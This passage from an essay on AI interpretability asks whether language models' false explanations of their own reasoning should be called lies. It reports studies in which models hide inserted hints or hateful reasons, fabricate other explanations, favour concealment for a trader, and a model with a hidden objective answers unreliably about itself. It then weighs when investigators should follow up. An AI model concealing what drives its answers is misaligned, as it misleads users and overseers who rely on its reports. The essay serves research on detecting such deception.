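Other researchers use stronger language. Hao and colleagues write that models "systematically conceal" the influence of the reasons inserted into their reasoning and "fabricate" other explanations, and Young titled a paper on unacknowledged hints *Lie to Me*. There is a serious case for such language. In many of these experiments, the true reason was in text the model could use, and one model often disclosed a mild reason but hid a hateful one inserted in the same place. A user who asks a direct question and gets a false answer is also misled, whatever the cause.

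Some of this research avoids the question of motive by defining a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, even if it doesn't aim to mislead anyone. This definition is broader than the one used here, and it still requires evidence of what the model believes.

When Shkolnikov told models that the trader's objective was to maximise returns, their preference for concealment rose, as one would expect if they were protecting the trader's profits. But it also rose, by a smaller amount, when concealment meant losing the profits, so the models were apparently not simply pursuing the objective. They may have picked up a general idea of how a profit-driven trader talks. Shkolnikov compares this to a person reading out a misleading script, who may deceive the listener without having devised the deception.

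Auditors can avoid the problem by describing only what they can check. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, counts a model as deceptive if it materially misrepresents something, for instance by claiming to have done work that the records show it did not do. The method ignores intent because a transcript does not reveal it. This makes the audit practical, but the category includes honest mistakes, so "deception" is a misleading name and "false self-report" would be clearer.

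### Probably innocent and still worth investigating

An investigator can have good reason to look into a false explanation even when they think it is probably innocent, as some made-up numbers illustrate.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is concealing something, then finds that its explanation leaves out an influence on its answer. If an innocent model would leave it out just as often as a concealing one, the chance remains 5%. Eftekharizadeh's experiment comes close to this, because nearly all the explanations left out the expert. If innocent models left out the influence only half the time and concealing ones always did, the omission would raise the chance to about 9.5%.

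Now suppose that the omission itself is uninformative, but a further test gives a result six times as likely under concealment (60% of cases) as in innocent cases (10%). For example, the model might mention the influence to readers who already know about it and leave it out for those who don't. Out of 1,000 omissions, the investigator would expect the following:

| Omissions | Concealment | Innocent | Chance of concealment |
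|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| The 125 with the suspicious result | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| The 875 without it | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

Even with the suspicious result, about three-quarters of the omissions are innocent. Whether to investigate them depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose missing a case of concealment does 20 times as much harm as a needless inquiry. If *p* is the chance of concealment, an inquiry is worthwhile when 20*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/21 (about 4.8%).

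If 5% of 1,000 omissions are concealment, investigating every omission is slightly better than investigating none. The 950 needless inquiries mean a loss of 950 units, compared with 1,000 for ignoring all 50 cases of concealment. Running the test and investigating only the suspicious results is much better. The loss is then 95 units for needless inquiries and 400 for the 20 cases the test misses, a total of 495, not counting the resources needed to run the test.

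This calculation assumes that an inquiry always uncovers concealment. If it succeeds only half the time, it is worthwhile only when the probability of concealment is above about 9%. Investigating every omission would then not be worthwhile, but investigating the suspicious ones still could be. Real inquiries may well miss a lot. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect lies told by other models. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, these detectors barely did better than models that were only given instructions, and larger models with instructions often beat them.

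Asking the suspect model directly may not help either. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B, and a version of it that they knew had a hidden objective, 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden aims and training. The paper concludes that neither version's answers about itself were reliable.

Summerfield and colleagues object to the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. They warn that letting the stakes influence how researchers assess evidence encourages groupthink and confirmation bias. They are right, but the example avoids this mistake because the figure of 20 affects only the decision to investigate. The chance of concealment is 24% however much harm concealment would do. An investigator who told the public that the model had lied, based on that 24%, would be making the mistake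 they describe.

### Why courts presume innocence

A criminal court that presumes a defendant innocent requires the prosecution to prove guilt, in many countries beyond reasonable doubt. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. The same calculation applies to investigating a model, except that failing to investigate a deceptive model is worse than investigating an innocent one.

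The law presumes innocence mainly because punishment can ruin an innocent person's life and because the state has far more power than the person it accuses. These reasons do not apply in the same way to checking a model. A check is not a punishment, and a developer that investigates its own model already controls it and holds the records. The comparison would be closer if models had interests that an accusation or retraining could harm, but whether they do is unsettled.

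The legal presumption of innocence is also narrower than "innocent by default" suggests. It does not imply that most defendants are innocent, and police can still investigate a suspect whom they could not yet convict. Similarly, it is a reason to be careful before announcing that a model lied, but not a reason to leave the model's false explanation unexamined. In other areas the burden of proof is reversed, so that a company that wants to sell a new medicine, for example, must first show that the medicine is safe. Deciding whether to rely on a model's explanations in hospitals or banks is more like approving a medicine than trying a defendant.

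A presumption should also give way to good evidence against it. Investigators would seldom find enough evidence to overturn a presumption of innocence, because lie detectors are unreliable and a model's reasoning can look honest right up to a deceptive answer. The opposite rule, treating every false explanation as concealment until someone proved it sincere, would be just as hard to overturn, because there is so little evidence that a model is sincere. The choice of default would therefore decide most cases.

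An investigator can report that the explanation was false and that its cause is unknown, without presuming either innocence or deceit. She can then decide how much further to investigate based on the stakes. She might reasonably stop there if a model misdescribes how it adds two numbers. But if a model that summarises loan applications misdescribes why it wrote harshly about an applicant, she should rerun it with the applicant's nationality changed before anyone uses its summaries to make another decision.
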